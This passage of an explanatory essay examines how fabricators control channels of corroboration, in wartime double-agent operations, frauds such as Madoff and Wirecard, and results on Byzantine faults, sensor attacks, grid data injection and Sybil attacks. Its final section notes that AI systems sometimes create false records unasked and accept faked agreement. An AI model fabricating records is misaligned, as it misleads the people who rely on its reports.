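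*Het Englandspiel en de geheime diensten in Londen* (Becker and Becker, 2024) describes how one capture then led to others. London announced each new arrival over radio links that the Germans already held, so German security police were waiting at the landing place. The captured operators brought more radios and codes. *Spy fiasco cost Britain 50 agents* (Lashmar and Staerck, 1998), which draws on SOE's files, reports that the Germans controlled 18 radio channels to London by April 1943. A memo written in London the next month described a Dutch sabotage organisation of 62 cells and some 420 men, "well equipped with stores and … ready for action", which existed only in the radio messages. Lashmar and Staerck count 56 agents sent by October 1943, only eight of whom survived.

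The missing checks should have stopped all this at the start. In 1949 the British Foreign Office explained to a Dutch parliamentary inquiry why they hadn't. It said that poor reception had garbled many messages, so London often couldn't tell whether a check was missing. It also said that agents forgot their instructions, and that SOE had learned in other countries that a missing check proved little. But Lauwers told the inquiry that SOE had stressed the checks in his training as *the* way to signal that he had lost his freedom.

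The Foreign Office's reasons might excuse ignoring one message, but they are much weaker for a year of messages. Suppose a free operator forgets his check half the time and a captured one always omits it. One missing check then doubles the odds that the Germans have him, and ten in a row multiply the odds by 1,024 if the lapses are independent. A man who never learned the procedure would omit the check every time, so ten omissions from him would be little more evidence of capture than one. But that explanation is less plausible when several operators keep omitting their checks. Even if a quarter of free operators had never learned the procedure, the chance of picking five such men at random would be only about 1 in 1,000.

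In a letter quoted by Becker and Becker, the Foreign Office said that several technical signs had meant little separately but together should have revealed the truth. SOE never seems to have considered them together. It even radioed one operator, "You ought to use your security checks", which told the Germans that the checks existed.

The quality of the coding was another clue. Rouse (1998), reviewing the memoir of Leo Marks, SOE's head of codes, explains that early in 1943 about 20% of agents' messages were indecipherable when they reached London. Frightened people coding in a hurry make mistakes, but Marks noticed that messages from the Netherlands were an exception. If each message from a free agent has a 20% chance of being indecipherable, the chance of twenty good ones in a row is about 1%, and the chance of fifty is about one in 70,000, whereas German cryptographers working safely at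 a desk could easily produce fifty.

Marks then set a trap by sending the Netherlands a deliberately garbled message that he thought only an expert could decipher. The reply convinced him that an expert had done so. His superior told him not to discuss the matter. Marks published this account more than fifty years later, and it puts him in a good light, but SOE's post-mortem supports the general point. Lashmar and Staerck found that the post-mortem traced serious doubts about the network to July 1942 and criticised the failure "to test suspicions".

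Warnings from outside the radio network began in early June 1943, when the Air Ministry, whose crews dropped the agents, raised the alarm. On 23 June a telegram to MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, reported that the Germans had arrested eight SOE parachutists. SOE investigated, but according to Becker and Becker the investigation mainly cast doubt on the telegram's source.

That August two captured agents, Pieter Dourlein and Ben Ubbink, escaped from the prison at Haaren and made their way to Switzerland. Their story reached London in a telegram from Bern, and a new investigation by SOE, MI5 and MI6 concluded that something was badly wrong. The two men's account was unlike anything in the radio messages. They knew who was operating the radios, because the Germans had arrested them on landing and held them with other agents whom London believed to be free.

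Even so, their interrogators distrusted them when they reached England in February 1944. The Germans had already sent a message, in the name of another SOE agent, saying that both men had changed sides. They were later detained from 27 May to 20 June 1944, according to Hansard (1953), the record of debates in Parliament. The minister said they were detained to make sure their escape story was genuine, and that this was no reflection on them. The earlier investigation had already confirmed the main part of their story, but the caution was understandable with the Normandy invasion imminent.

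By then the Germans knew that the operation was nearly over. The CIA's *North Pole Documents* (1964), a research note on captured German papers, describes a memo of 24 November 1943 in which Hermann Giskes, the Abwehr officer in charge, judged that after another escape from the prison, deceiving London over his 11 remaining radio links was practically hopeless. London's messages had become dull, as Time noted in its review of Giskes's memoirs. Giskes ended the operation at the start of April 1944 with a message mocking the British for trying to do business in the Netherlands without his help.

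Some Dutch writers later thought the British mistakes were too serious to be accidental. They suspected a traitor in SOE, or a British plan to sacrifice the agents to mislead Germany. In 1949 a Foreign Office official, Ivo Mallet, considered treachery, two versions of a deliberate sacrifice, and stupidity, laziness or carelessness. He thought the last of these explanations was the least unlikely. The Foreign Office wanted to protect Britain's reputation, but incompetence was an unflattering explanation, and it also fits SOE's internal post-mortem.

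### A defector from Havana

In 1987 Florentino Aspillaga, a Cuban intelligence officer, defected to the United States and revealed that dozens of the CIA's agents in Cuba had been working for the Cuban government. Reuters' *Fidel Castro, spy master, bedeviled U.S* (2012) puts their number at four dozen over almost three decades. The Cuban government then had little left to hide, and that July Cuban television began a series on the CIA in which double agents told their stories, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Duped CIA, ‘Double Agents’ Claim*.

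The series was propaganda, but it also confirmed what Aspillaga had said. The Washington Free Beacon's *CIA Fooled by Massive Cold War Double-Agent Failure* says the series revealed 27 of the false agents and the communications and photographic equipment the CIA had given them.

The Cubans controlled the agents and everything they reported. The CIA had given some of the agents lie detector tests, and they had passed. But a lie detector test is only another way of questioning the suspect, so it adds no channel that the fabricator doesn't already control. The Americans also underestimated the Cubans. Spyscape's *How Cuban Spies Became World Class Intelligence Traffickers* quotes the former CIA analyst Brian Latell, who wrote that until the summer of 1987 the Cubans "were viewed as bush-league amateurs". An officer who believes that will put the chance of one Cuban office running dozens of his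 agents close to zero, so the agents' agreement will look like strong evidence.

Benjamin Fischer, formerly the CIA's chief historian, found that all the CIA's agents in East Germany had been false as well, according to the Washington Free Beacon's report on his article. Markus Wolf, the East German spymaster, had boasted of this in his memoirs. Spymasters have reason to exaggerate, but two former senior CIA officials, Bobby Ray Inman and Robert Gates, also acknowledged the failure.

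In Moscow, the KGB and its successor ran double agents against the CIA from 1986 to 1994 with the help of Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who was spying for them. Ames gave them something close to the feedback that codebreaking had given the British. The CIA admitted in 1995 that it had issued 35 reports based on double agents and 60 more based on sources it suspected Moscow of controlling. (Fischer had sued the CIA over his treatment, so he was hardly a neutral critic, but these figures are the agency's own.)

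Fischer partly blamed the CIA's dependence on volunteers. An agency that mostly accepts people who offer their services lets its opponent choose its sources. Ten volunteers may seem unconnected even when one office has sent them all.

### Madoff's missing shares

For decades, Bernard Madoff took investors' money, told them he was buying shares in large American companies, and sent them regular statements of trades he never made. The statements, trading records and explanations all came from his office, and a tiny accounting firm approved the accounts. His staff even faked reports from the Depository Trust Company, the central depository through which American brokers hold most of their shares.

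In 2009 the inspector general of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) published a report on how the agency had missed Bernard Madoff's fraud. The SEC had received six substantial complaints since 1992 and had carried out three examinations and two investigations. Its staff studied Madoff's records, questioned him and caught him in contradictions, but they never verified his trades with an independent party.

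SEC investigators came close to exposing Madoff in May 2006, when he gave them his account number at the depository. He later told the inspector general that he had thought it was all over, since a single call would show that the shares weren't there. Nobody called the depository, where the account then held about a hundredth of what was listed on the statements of just one of his client funds.

The SEC did receive some outside information that contradicted Madoff's account. Examiners asked a bank through which he claimed to clear trades whether he had traded in a certain period, and the bank reported no activity. Investigators asked the body that supervised brokers whether he had held options on a certain date and learned that he had not. The staff pursued neither answer. In an earlier examination, they had drafted a letter requesting independent data on his trades but decided not to send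 it because reviewing the reply would take too long.

Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst, had been warning the SEC since 2000 that Madoff's stated strategy would have required more options than existed in the whole market. But the fraud ended only in December 2008, when the financial crisis led clients to ask for about $7 billion. Madoff had made up the balances on their statements and didn't have the money to pay them.

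### Parmalat, Wirecard and the auditor's letter

An auditor can check whether a company has the money it claims by asking its bank. Auditors call this a *confirmation*, and its value depends on who handles the letters to and from the bank.

Parmalat, an Italian dairy company, claimed that a subsidiary in the Cayman Islands held €3.95 billion at Bank of America. The subsidiary's auditor asked the bank to confirm the balance and received a letter on the bank's headed paper confirming it. By most accounts, the request had gone through Parmalat's own mail system and someone at the company had forged the reply. The balance sheet and the letter matched because both came from Parmalat. In December 2003, after Parmalat had struggled to repay a €150 million bond, Bank of America said that the account did not exist, and the company collapsed within days.

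Wirecard, a German payments company, said that a trustee was managing €1.9 billion of its money in trust accounts in Asia. For several years its auditor, EY, accepted confirmations from the trustee and documents from Wirecard instead of obtaining them from the Singapore bank that supposedly held the money. The trustee looked like an independent source, but his confirmations were reliable only if he was honest, and EY needed the bank's answer to check that.

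The supposed money later moved to the Philippines, under a new trustee. Press reports after the collapse described video calls in which people posing as bank employees reassured the auditors. In June 2020 the two Philippine banks told EY that the documents about the accounts were false and that Wirecard wasn't a customer. Wirecard filed for insolvency less than two weeks later. One of the banks said that one of its junior employees had forged a certificate, so even a letter from someone inside a genuine bank may not have the bank's approval.

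American auditors adopted confirmation as a standard procedure after 1938, when it emerged that a drug company, McKesson & Robbins, had invented much of its inventory and many of its customers. In a confirmation, the auditor must decide what to ask, send the request directly to the outside party and receive the reply directly. If the company handles either letter, it can block the request, or alter or forge the reply.

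Sending a confirmation request yourself is not enough if the fabricator supplied the address. Russell Wasendorf, who ran the American brokerage Peregrine Financial, forged bank statements for nearly twenty years and printed on them the address of a post office box he rented. Auditors posted their confirmation form to the bank at that address and opened the reply themselves, but Wasendorf had filled in the form and forged a bank officer's signature. The fraud ended in 2012, when a regulator switched to electronic confirmations that went straight to the bank. The clerk would make the same mistake by calling the number at the bottom of the email.

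The current American version of the rule is AS 2310, *The Auditor's Use of Confirmation*. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States, adopted it in 2023, and it applies to financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025. The main requirements are these:

- The auditor must confirm cash held by third parties, or obtain equally good evidence by directly accessing the third party's records. The previous version had no specific requirement to confirm cash.
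- The auditor, and not the company's internal audit staff, must select the items, send the requests and receive the replies.
- If the requests or replies pass through an intermediary, such as an electronic confirmation service, the auditor must consider whether someone could intercept or alter them there.
- The auditor must look into signs that a reply is unreliable and must seek other evidence if doubts remain.

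A request to the trustee alone would not have served this rule's purpose, because the bank held the records. But the older standards also told auditors to keep control of their letters, and a new standard doesn't guarantee that auditors will follow it. It also doesn't fully protect against a dishonest bank employee. A second request to a different department would help, if the auditor finds that department's address without help from the company or that employee.

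### Do victims explain contradictions away?

None of the fabricators in these cases had complete control over the channels, and most of the victims received some warning. Heuer would have expected the victims to explain such warnings away.

People can keep believing something after the evidence for it has been discredited. Heuer describes an experiment in which people tried to tell real suicide notes from invented ones and received scores unrelated to their performance. They still believed they were good or bad at the task after the researchers explained that the scores were meaningless. Similarly, an intelligence officer who hears that an agent is under enemy control may decide that the agent's reports were true anyway, or may doubt the warning because the reports have convinced him.

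He also cites Barton Whaley's study of 68 cases of strategic surprise or deception between 1914 and 1968. Deception succeeded in 91% of the cases where someone tried it. None of the deceivers kept their plans perfectly secret, and every case had some warnings.

These figures are weaker evidence than they look. A collection of surprises will contain few cases in which the target heeded a warning, because a target that heeded one usually wasn't surprised. And once an attack has happened, historians can pick out the relevant warning from hundreds of reports that suggested something else. The study shows that deception can succeed despite leaks, but not how often leaks ruin it.

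The cases in this section offer a different test, since all but Ostro's ended in exposure.

| Fabricator | Channels held | What the victim checked | What the victim left unchecked | What ended the deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German counter-intelligence (Englandspiel) | Captured agents' radios and the parties that met new agents | The content of the messages | Missing security checks and faultless coding | Two escaped prisoners |
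| Cuban intelligence | The CIA's agents and their reports | Some of the agents, with lie detectors | Whether one service ran them all | A defector |
| Ostro | His own reports and those of his imaginary agents | Not known | Whether the agents existed | The end of the war |
| Madoff | Statements, trading records and imitation depository reports | His records and his explanations | His account at the depository | Withdrawals he couldn't pay |
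| Parmalat | The accounts and the letters to and from the bank | A letter on the bank's paper | Whether the bank had written it | Trouble repaying debt, then the bank's denial |
| Wirecard | The accounts, the trustees and forged bank documents | The trustees' confirmations | The banks' own records | The banks' denials |

Several of the warnings were discounted, as Heuer predicted. SOE doubted the telegram about the eight arrests, and the SEC didn't pursue two contradictory answers. When the *Financial Times* reported in 2019 that Wirecard had falsified its accounts, the German financial regulator banned investors from betting against the company's shares and filed a criminal complaint that included the journalists. It suspected that speculators were attacking the company to profit from a fall in the share price. Speculators do sometimes spread false rumours, so the explanation wasn't absurd,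 but it led the regulator to treat evidence of fraud as evidence of a plot against the company.

Other warnings worked quickly, and Parmalat and Wirecard collapsed within days of banks denying that they held the money. Warnings seem to work faster when they are harder to explain away. People could dismiss a newspaper report as mistaken or an escaped prisoner as a spy, and Madoff could account for his missing options by saying that he traded them privately with European firms. A bank's denial that an account exists leaves believers with few explanations, because the claim was about that bank's own records.

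An answer also has more effect when its recipient has to act on it. EY needed the banks' replies before it could sign Wirecard's accounts, whereas the SEC's staff had no such obligation and could move on to other work. So a channel the fabricator doesn't control is most dangerous when someone uses it to put a precise question to whoever holds the facts, and can't finish the job without an answer.

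Direct knowledge of the deception can do the same. Dourlein, Ubbink and Aspillaga revealed who was behind the reports from the Netherlands and Cuba, which discredited all of them at once, without having to show that any particular report was false. No further report about Dutch sabotage could have done that, because London would only have had to decide which agent was mistaken.

But victims shouldn't believe every warning. Heuer cites ten cases from Whaley's research in which one side obtained the other's detailed plans before an attack. Five of the plans were genuine and five were fake. The recipients accepted all five fakes and rejected four of the genuine plans, so they judged only one of the ten correctly, when guessing would have got about five right. In November 1977 Israeli military intelligence thought that Egyptian President Sadat's offer to visit Jerusalem was probably a cover for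 an attack, but he came to make peace.

Heuer therefore doubted that greater alertness would help much. Someone who suspects deception has to decide which evidence to reject, and will usually reject whatever doesn't fit his existing beliefs. If the deceiver has been reinforcing those beliefs, the rejected evidence will be the true evidence. Suspicion can also continue indefinitely, because almost any fact can be explained as something an enemy planted. Heuer recommended listing the rival explanations in advance, including deception, and asking what evidence each would produce and whether any of it is missing.

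The SEC could have used that method without trusting Madoff or Markopolos. The depository would have had billions of dollars' worth of shares in Madoff's name if he was honest, and hardly any if he was a fraud. London could have asked a Dutch operator something about his private life that he had never told the Germans, though a prisoner might have answered under duress.

### Deceptions missing from the record

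A comparison of exposed fabricators can show how deceptions end, but not how often they do, because it leaves out fabricators nobody has discovered. Daniel, Herbig and colleagues (1980), in *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception*, say that almost all deceptions come to light in the end "as events unfold". That is reasonable for a lie about the time and place of an attack, because the attack eventually happens. But the attack may not expose the liar. The Germans found out that the main landing was in Normandy and continued to trust Garbo.

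The public learned the full story of the double-cross system because the people who ran it chose to tell it. Norman Holmes Pearson, an American who had worked on counter-espionage with MI6, wrote in the foreword to Masterman's book that accounts based on German sources still seemed to give a different version of German espionage in England. He took this as proof of how well the deception had worked. A historian with only the German files might have listed Garbo among Germany's best spies.

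The public learned about the East German double agents after East Germany had ceased to exist. If the state had survived, its former officers would probably not have written memoirs about the agents. A list of known deceptions drawn up in 1985 would have omitted the East German, Cuban and Madoff cases, all of which were then in progress.

The record also misses deceptions that failed at once. The CIA's note on the Dutch operation mentions Willem van der Reyden, a radio operator whom the Germans captured shortly before Lauwers. According to one of the German officers involved, they persuaded him to call London under their control but gave up when London didn't answer. Giskes left this out of his memoirs. Auditors must also sometimes stop a fraud in its first year because a bank tells them the account doesn't exist, and few people outside the firm would hear of it. Simple checks may therefore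 work more often than famous frauds suggest.

The missing cases make it risky to rely on the endings in the table. Madoff and Parmalat came under pressure because they owed money that creditors eventually wanted. A fabricator who never has to pay anyone, and whose false claim no event disproves, would escape that kind of exposure.

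## How many channels must a fabricator control?

None of the fabricators in the historical cases controlled every channel, yet several succeeded for years. How many they needed depended partly on how many their victims had. *Deception Maxims*, a 1980 CIA study, uses the name *Jones's lemma* for the rule that deception gets harder as the number of channels available to the target increases. The lemma adds that, within limits, the more channels the deceiver controls, the more likely the target is to believe the deception.

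The rule takes its name from R. V. Jones, a physicist who worked on British scientific intelligence during the Second World War. He observed that telephone hoaxes are easy because the hoaxer has only a voice to imitate. Strips of metal foil dropped from aircraft produced false radar echoes, and worked best when the enemy had only radar, all on one frequency. The most successful naval mines exploded only when they detected a ship's magnetism, sound and effect on water pressure together, so a decoy would have to be very much like a ship to set them off.

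In *Some Lessons in Intelligence*, a 1993 talk at the CIA, Jones described intelligence and deception as a contest over channels. The intelligence side opens as many as it can, hoping the deceiver will fail to block some of them. The deceiver sends false signals, preferably consistent ones, through as many as it can. Jones advised intelligence officers to add channels and make each one more sophisticated, so that genuine signals would be harder to imitate.

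He also pointed out that each channel is a chain of links. A German radio message passed from the operators who intercepted it to codebreakers, then to people who corrected errors, to editors, and finally to Jones. Channels that look separate may share a link, and a fabricator who controls that link controls all of them. In December 1943 the American chiefs of staff had to rely on British reports about Germany's flying bomb and wondered whether the Germans had planted the evidence. They sent a physicist, H. P. Robertson, to look at the work behind the reports, and it convinced him within an hour.

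Jones's lemma doesn't give the number of channels a fabricator must control. Engineers have proved such numbers for computers and sensors, where they can specify exactly what a liar can do.

### Three generals and one liar

A faulty computer may send conflicting values to the computers that depend on it. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes this as a problem for an army. Several generals have surrounded a city and can communicate only by messenger. One of them, the commander, orders the others, his lieutenants, to attack or retreat. Some of the generals, possibly including the commander, may be traitors, and a traitor may say anything to anyone. The generals need a procedure which ensures that all loyal lieutenants obey the same order and that, if the commander is loyal, they obey the order he gave.

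If one of three generals is a traitor, they can't guarantee both that a loyal lieutenant obeys a loyal commander and that two loyal lieutenants do the same thing. Suppose the commander tells the first lieutenant to attack, but the second lieutenant says that the commander told him to retreat. Either the second lieutenant is lying, or the commander is a traitor who gave them different orders. The first lieutenant receives the same messages in both cases, so he can't tell which is true. He has to attack, because the commander may be loyal. By the same reasoning, a loyal second lieutenant who receives an order to retreat has to retreat. A treacherous commander can therefore make one loyal lieutenant attack while the other retreats.

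A fourth general solves the problem. Each of the three lieutenants tells the other two what order he received, and each then follows the majority. If the commander is loyal and one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant has two true reports and at most one false report. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal, so they have the same three reports and make the same decision.

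It takes at least 3*m* + 1 generals to cope with *m* traitors, so one traitor requires four generals and two require seven. Lamport and colleagues proved this by reducing it to the case of three generals. If 3*m* generals could cope with *m* traitors, then three generals could cope with one traitor by each playing the parts of *m* generals, which is impossible.

The difficulty arises because a traitor can misreport what someone else said. Signatures prevent this if nobody can forge a loyal general's signature or change a message he has signed without detection, and everyone can check signatures. A lieutenant then can't invent an order from a loyal commander. If the commander signs two different orders, the lieutenants will discover this when they compare orders, and both can fall back on a default such as retreating. Lamport and colleagues proved that with signed messages, a procedure exists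 for any number of traitors.

Even with signed messages, if the commander sends everyone the same bad order, every loyal lieutenant will obey it. In the same way, the procedure can make a group of computers use the same reading from a faulty instrument, but it can't correct the reading. If every route between a commander and a lieutenant passes through traitors, the traitors can withhold a signed order even though they can't forge one, and no procedure can guarantee that it arrives.

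### Fewer than half the sensors

Someone who can consult every source directly can tolerate a larger share of liars than someone who must rely on what one source says about another. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, studied a controller that works out the state of a system, such as a chemical plant, from its sensors. An attacker can make some of the sensors report any values. They proved that no method can guarantee the right answer if the attacker controls half or more of the sensors.

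If an attacker alters two of four thermometers in the same tank, so that two read 20 degrees and two read 80, no one can tell from the readings which pair was altered. With five thermometers, the three unaltered ones would be the majority.

Most sensors measure different things, so the exact condition is stricter. A plant can withstand *q* corrupted sensors only if any two of its states produce different readings on more than 2*q* sensors. If only 2*q* sensors differed, the attacker could make half of them show the false state while the other half showed the true one. The readings would then fit both states equally well, with *q* corrupted sensors in either case.

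A sensor therefore doesn't count if it would give the same reading whether or not the lie was true. A plant may have 100 sensors, but if only three respond to a leak in a particular tank, the controller can withstand an attack on just one of those three. Watching for longer may help, because the leak may affect other sensors later, but the controller can never withstand an attack on half the sensors. In the clerk's case, ten people who can confirm that the supplier exists can't help the clerk decide whether it has changed banks.

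Fawzi and colleagues proved that almost all systems can withstand the corruption of just under half their sensors, the largest number possible. "Almost all" means that a system with randomly chosen parameters would have zero probability of being an exception. Real systems are not designed at random, however, and a power grid can be an exception because most of its meters respond to only a few nearby parts.

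### Readings altered to fit one another

A power grid's control centre uses meter readings to calculate quantities it doesn't measure directly. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed how an attacker could exploit this calculation. They used a simplified model in which the readings *z* depend on the state of the grid *x* and on small meter errors *e*:

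$$z = Hx + e$$

The matrix *H* describes the grid's layout and determines what each meter should read in any given state. The control centre finds the state *x̂* that best fits the readings, then calculates how far the readings are from those expected in that state. If the distance is above a threshold, at least one meter is probably wrong.

An attacker who knows *H* can pass this test. To make the state appear to change by *c*, the attacker adds *Hc* to the readings, which is exactly how they would change if the state really had changed by *c*. The estimated state then moves by *c* too, and the distance stays the same:

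$$\lVert (z + Hc) - H(\hat{x} + c) \rVert = \lVert z - H\hat{x} \rVert$$

Suppose three meters measure the power flowing along one line. The true flow is 100 megawatts, and each meter is typically off by about 1 megawatt. The best estimate is the average of the three readings. An alarm threshold of about 2.4 would give a false alarm one time in twenty. An attacker adds 30 megawatts to one, two or all three readings.

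| Meters altered | Readings | Estimated flow | Distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99, 100, 101 | 100 | 1.4 | No alarm |
| One | 129, 100, 101 | 110 | 23.3 | Alarm, and the altered meter fits worst |
| Two | 129, 130, 101 | 120 | 23.3 | Alarm, and the honest meter fits worst |
| Three | 129, 130, 131 | 130 | 1.4 | No alarm |

An early response to an alarm was to discard the reading that fitted worst and run the test again. If one of the three meters has been altered, this leaves readings of 100 and 101, which are close to the true value. If two have been altered, it discards the reading from the unaltered meter and leaves 129 and 130, which agree closely enough to pass. The attacker therefore needs two meters to make the control centre accept a false figure after an alarm, and all three to prevent the alarm.

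Liu and colleagues proved that if a grid has *m* meters and *n* unknown quantities, an attacker who controls any *m* − *n* + 1 meters can always carry out an undetectable attack. In the example, that is 3 − 1 + 1, or all three meters. In the largest grid they tested, with 1,122 meters and 299 unknowns, it is 824. In their simulations with randomly chosen meters, an attacker needed between 30% and 70% of the grid's meters to have a reasonable chance of success.

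But an attacker who chose the weakest point needed to control only four meters in each test grid. If a single line joins a station to the rest of the grid, a change in the station's state affects four readings: the power entering or leaving the station, the same quantity at its neighbour, and the flow at each end of the line. The other 1,118 meters in the largest grid would read the same. By the condition that Fawzi and colleagues proved, altering just two of those four readings would leave the control centre unable to tell from one set of readings which pair was false.

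These attacks would be difficult in practice. The attacker has to get into the right meters and know the grid's layout. Power companies usually keep the layout secret, although Liu and colleagues point out that maps and satellite photographs reveal some of it. A longer 2011 version of their paper discusses other practical limits. To deceive people, a fabricator needs similar knowledge of how their sources relate to one another. The Twenty Committee, for example, had to know what a German pilot could photograph before it let an agent describe a port.

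### One liar with many names

Each of these limits depends on counting participants, so a liar who can invent participants can get around it. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) describes how this can happen in networks that keep copies of a file on several computers in case one is faulty or hostile. If one computer can pose as many, it may end up holding every copy. Douceur called this a *Sybil attack*, after a book about a woman said to have many personalities.

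A group of 67 generals who send unsigned messages can cope with 22 traitors. If the group has only one traitor, but that traitor poses as 33 different generals, it appears to have 99 members, 33 of whom lie. It would need at least 100 members to cope with 33 liars.

Douceur asked how a computer could tell whether two unfamiliar identities on a network belonged to different machines. The only direct method is to give them work that one machine couldn't do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles in a short time. Even then, a machine with ten times the power of the weakest honest participant can pass as ten participants. If the tests happen at different times, it can pass as any number, because it can finish one puzzle before starting the next.

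Asking existing members to vouch for new ones doesn't solve the problem. If a network admits anyone whom three members vouch for, three false members can vouch for a fourth, and then for as many more as they like. Douceur concluded that without a central authority to issue identities, a network could prevent the attack only under conditions that no large network could meet. All participants would need nearly equal resources, and they would have to test every identity at the same time. If they relied on vouching, each new identity would also need more members to vouch for it than there were faulty participants.

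Some networks implicitly depend on such an authority. A network that identifies computers by their internet addresses relies on whoever assigns the addresses, and could lose its protection if the method of assigning them changed. A clerk who assumes that two phone numbers belong to two people relies on phone companies in the same way, but a thief can easily buy a second phone. Garbo also carried out a Sybil attack when he invented 27 sub-agents.

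### Checking a website from several places

The web uses a system of corroboration on a large scale that was designed with attackers in mind. A browser checks that it has reached the right website by examining the site's *certificate*, which is issued by an organisation called a certificate authority. Before issuing one, the authority must check that the applicant controls the site's domain (its name on the web), for example by asking the applicant to put a certain code on the site and then looking for it there.

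An attacker can interfere with this check without breaking into the site. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol to share which internet addresses they can reach, and a dishonest operator can announce a route to addresses that belong to someone else. If the certificate authority's request follows the false route, it reaches the attacker's computer, which returns the right code, and the authority issues the attacker a certificate for somebody else's website. Trustico's *Understanding Multi-Perspective Issuance Corroboration (MPIC)* explains that an attacker could also use a false route to get around a site owner's instructions about which authorities may issue certificates for the site.

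False routes often affect only part of the internet, so the same request from another region may still reach the real site. In August 2024 the CA/Browser Forum (2024), which sets rules for certificate authorities, adopted a requirement that they check from several places, called *Multi-Perspective Issuance Corroboration*. According to the forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*, its rules become mandatory only when software suppliers, such as browser makers, adopt and enforce them.

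The requirement took effect in September 2025 with two remote locations in addition to the authority's main one. According to a schedule from SwissSign, a certificate authority, the number rose to three in March 2026 and four in June, and will rise to five in December (on the 15th, according to The SSL Store's *An Explainer Guide on Multi-Perspective Issuance Corroboration (MPIC)*). At least two of the locations must come under different regional registries, the bodies that allocate internet addresses. Agreement among all the locations isn't always required.

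The rule's text, *Multi-Perspective Issuance Corroboration*, treats two locations as distinct only if they are at least 500 kilometres apart. Distance is a rough substitute for independence, because two distant locations may still use the same network provider. If a check fails, the authority may retry without limit, but it can't count confirmations from earlier attempts. Otherwise, an attacker who could fool only one location at a time could collect a full set of confirmations over several days. Similarly, one computer can pass as many if the tests happen at different times.

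Sending requests from more locations doesn't help if the attacker controls the website itself, because every request then reaches the attacker. For the same reason, the clerk would gain nothing by calling the number in the thief's email from five different phones.

### What carries over to people

The theorems about generals and sensors assume a known list of participants and a known limit on how many of them are corrupt. Fawzi and colleagues also assume that the attacker controls the same sensors throughout, which is reasonable if breaking into another sensor takes much longer than reading all of the sensors. The clerk has neither a list nor a limit, because the thief could supply another contact at any time.

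The clerk also can't safely assume that a thief who controls one channel is unlikely to control most of them. Suppose there are five channels and the thief has a 10% chance of controlling each. If the thief has to take over each one separately, the chance of controlling at least three is under 1%. With nine channels, the chance of controlling at least five is about 0.1%. But if one stolen password opens every channel, the chance of controlling a majority is 10% however many there are. The same all-or-nothing risk limits the likelihood ratio in the control formula.

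A fabricator can ignore any channel that would look the same whether the claim was true or false, because that channel can't expose a false claim. The number of channels the fabricator must control also depends on what the target requires before accepting a claim. Suppose five channels bear on a claim and the honest ones are always right.

| What the target requires | Channels needed to get a lie accepted | Channels needed to block a true claim |
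|---|---|---|
| Any one confirmation | 1 | 5 |
| A majority | 3 | 3 |
| Agreement from all five | 5 | 1 |

Requiring all five to agree gives the best protection against lies, but it lets someone who controls a single channel block a true claim. Honest mistakes, which the table leaves out, would also block some true claims. The best rule depends on how much harm would come from accepting a false claim and from blocking a true one. The clerk can usually delay a payment for a day, so one denial is a good reason to stop. A general who must decide whether to attack tonight may not be able to wait for every report to agree.

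A fabricator needs to control only the channels whose contradictions the victim would act on, and victims often act on fewer contradictions than they think. The SEC didn't act on answers from outside parties that contradicted Madoff, and London didn't act on the missing security checks.

The control centre in Liu and colleagues' model has a fixed set of meters that the attacker can study in advance, but a person can look for a new source when two disagree. The clerk might ask the driver who delivers the supplier's goods whether the company has changed banks. The driver may not know, but the thief probably hasn't prepared for the question.

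## Do AI systems produce false corroboration, and are they taken in by it?

MI5 could need a case officer, a radio operator and two guards to keep one false source going. Software can now write the messages and imitate the faces and voices, and other software often reads the result on someone's behalf. People use AI to fake agreement between sources, and AI systems accept faked agreement. AI systems also sometimes create false records that nobody asked for. Evidence for one of these problems is not evidence for the others.

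### A video call with one real participant

In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong finance department of Arup, a British engineering firm, received an email about a secret transaction, apparently from the chief financial officer in the UK. Fortune (2024) reported that he was suspicious at first but then joined a video conference with what looked like the financial officer and other colleagues. Over about a week he made 15 transfers to five bank accounts, totalling US$25.6 million according to the South China Morning Post's *UK multinational Arup confirmed as victim of HK$200 million deepfake scam*.

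Everyone else on the call was fake. A police officer quoted by Hong Kong Free Press (2024) said the fraudsters had found video and audio of the real people on YouTube and used deepfake software, which imitates a person's face or voice. The Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to a legislator in June 2024, adds that the conference was a recording. The fraudster gave instructions, ended the call on a pretext and sent further instructions by instant message.

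The employee therefore had an email, several familiar faces and a series of instant messages, all from one fabricator. The faces were probably so convincing because few people in early 2024 expected a thief to be able to fake a roomful of colleagues. By R. V. Jones's reasoning about telephone hoaxes, a video call should have been much harder to fake than a phone call. Once the software is cheap, a video call is much weaker evidence, although it looks the same.

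A recording can't respond to an unexpected question, so asking one might have exposed the fraud. According to the Macao government, it was discovered only when staff contacted the company's headquarters. Such frauds were still rare then. Hong Kong police began counting deepfake frauds separately in 2023 and had recorded three by the end of May 2024.

### A reason not to ask anyone

In the best-documented recent case, federal prosecutors in New York announced an indictment on 5 November 2026 alleging that three people and their accomplices targeted thousands of companies, imitated chief executives and lawyers with the help of AI, and took about $129 million. *A fake CEO, then a fake lawyer* (Heaton, 2026) reports that none of the three has stood trial on these charges and that lawyers for one of them deny the charges.

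*Deepfakes Don't Wire Money* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an email from the indictment that was sent in the chief executive's name to an employee of a New York investment bank in October 2024. It came with a nondisclosure agreement, sent through an online document-signing service, and named an outside lawyer for the employee to call. The lawyer would have seemed to confirm the executive's request, but the employee had got the lawyer's name from the email itself, just as the auditors had got an address for the bank from Wasendorf's forged bank statements.

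The indictment also quotes a handwritten script for the fake lawyer. If an employee asked whether anyone else had signed the agreement, the lawyer was to say that the boss had expected the question and that nobody else had signed yet. The employee then could not consult a colleague without breaking a promise to the chief executive. Brinsa reports that an employee at the investment bank authorised a payment of about $2.85 million, but the back office stopped it. Other companies paid, including a British technology firm that reportedly lost about $11.5 million.

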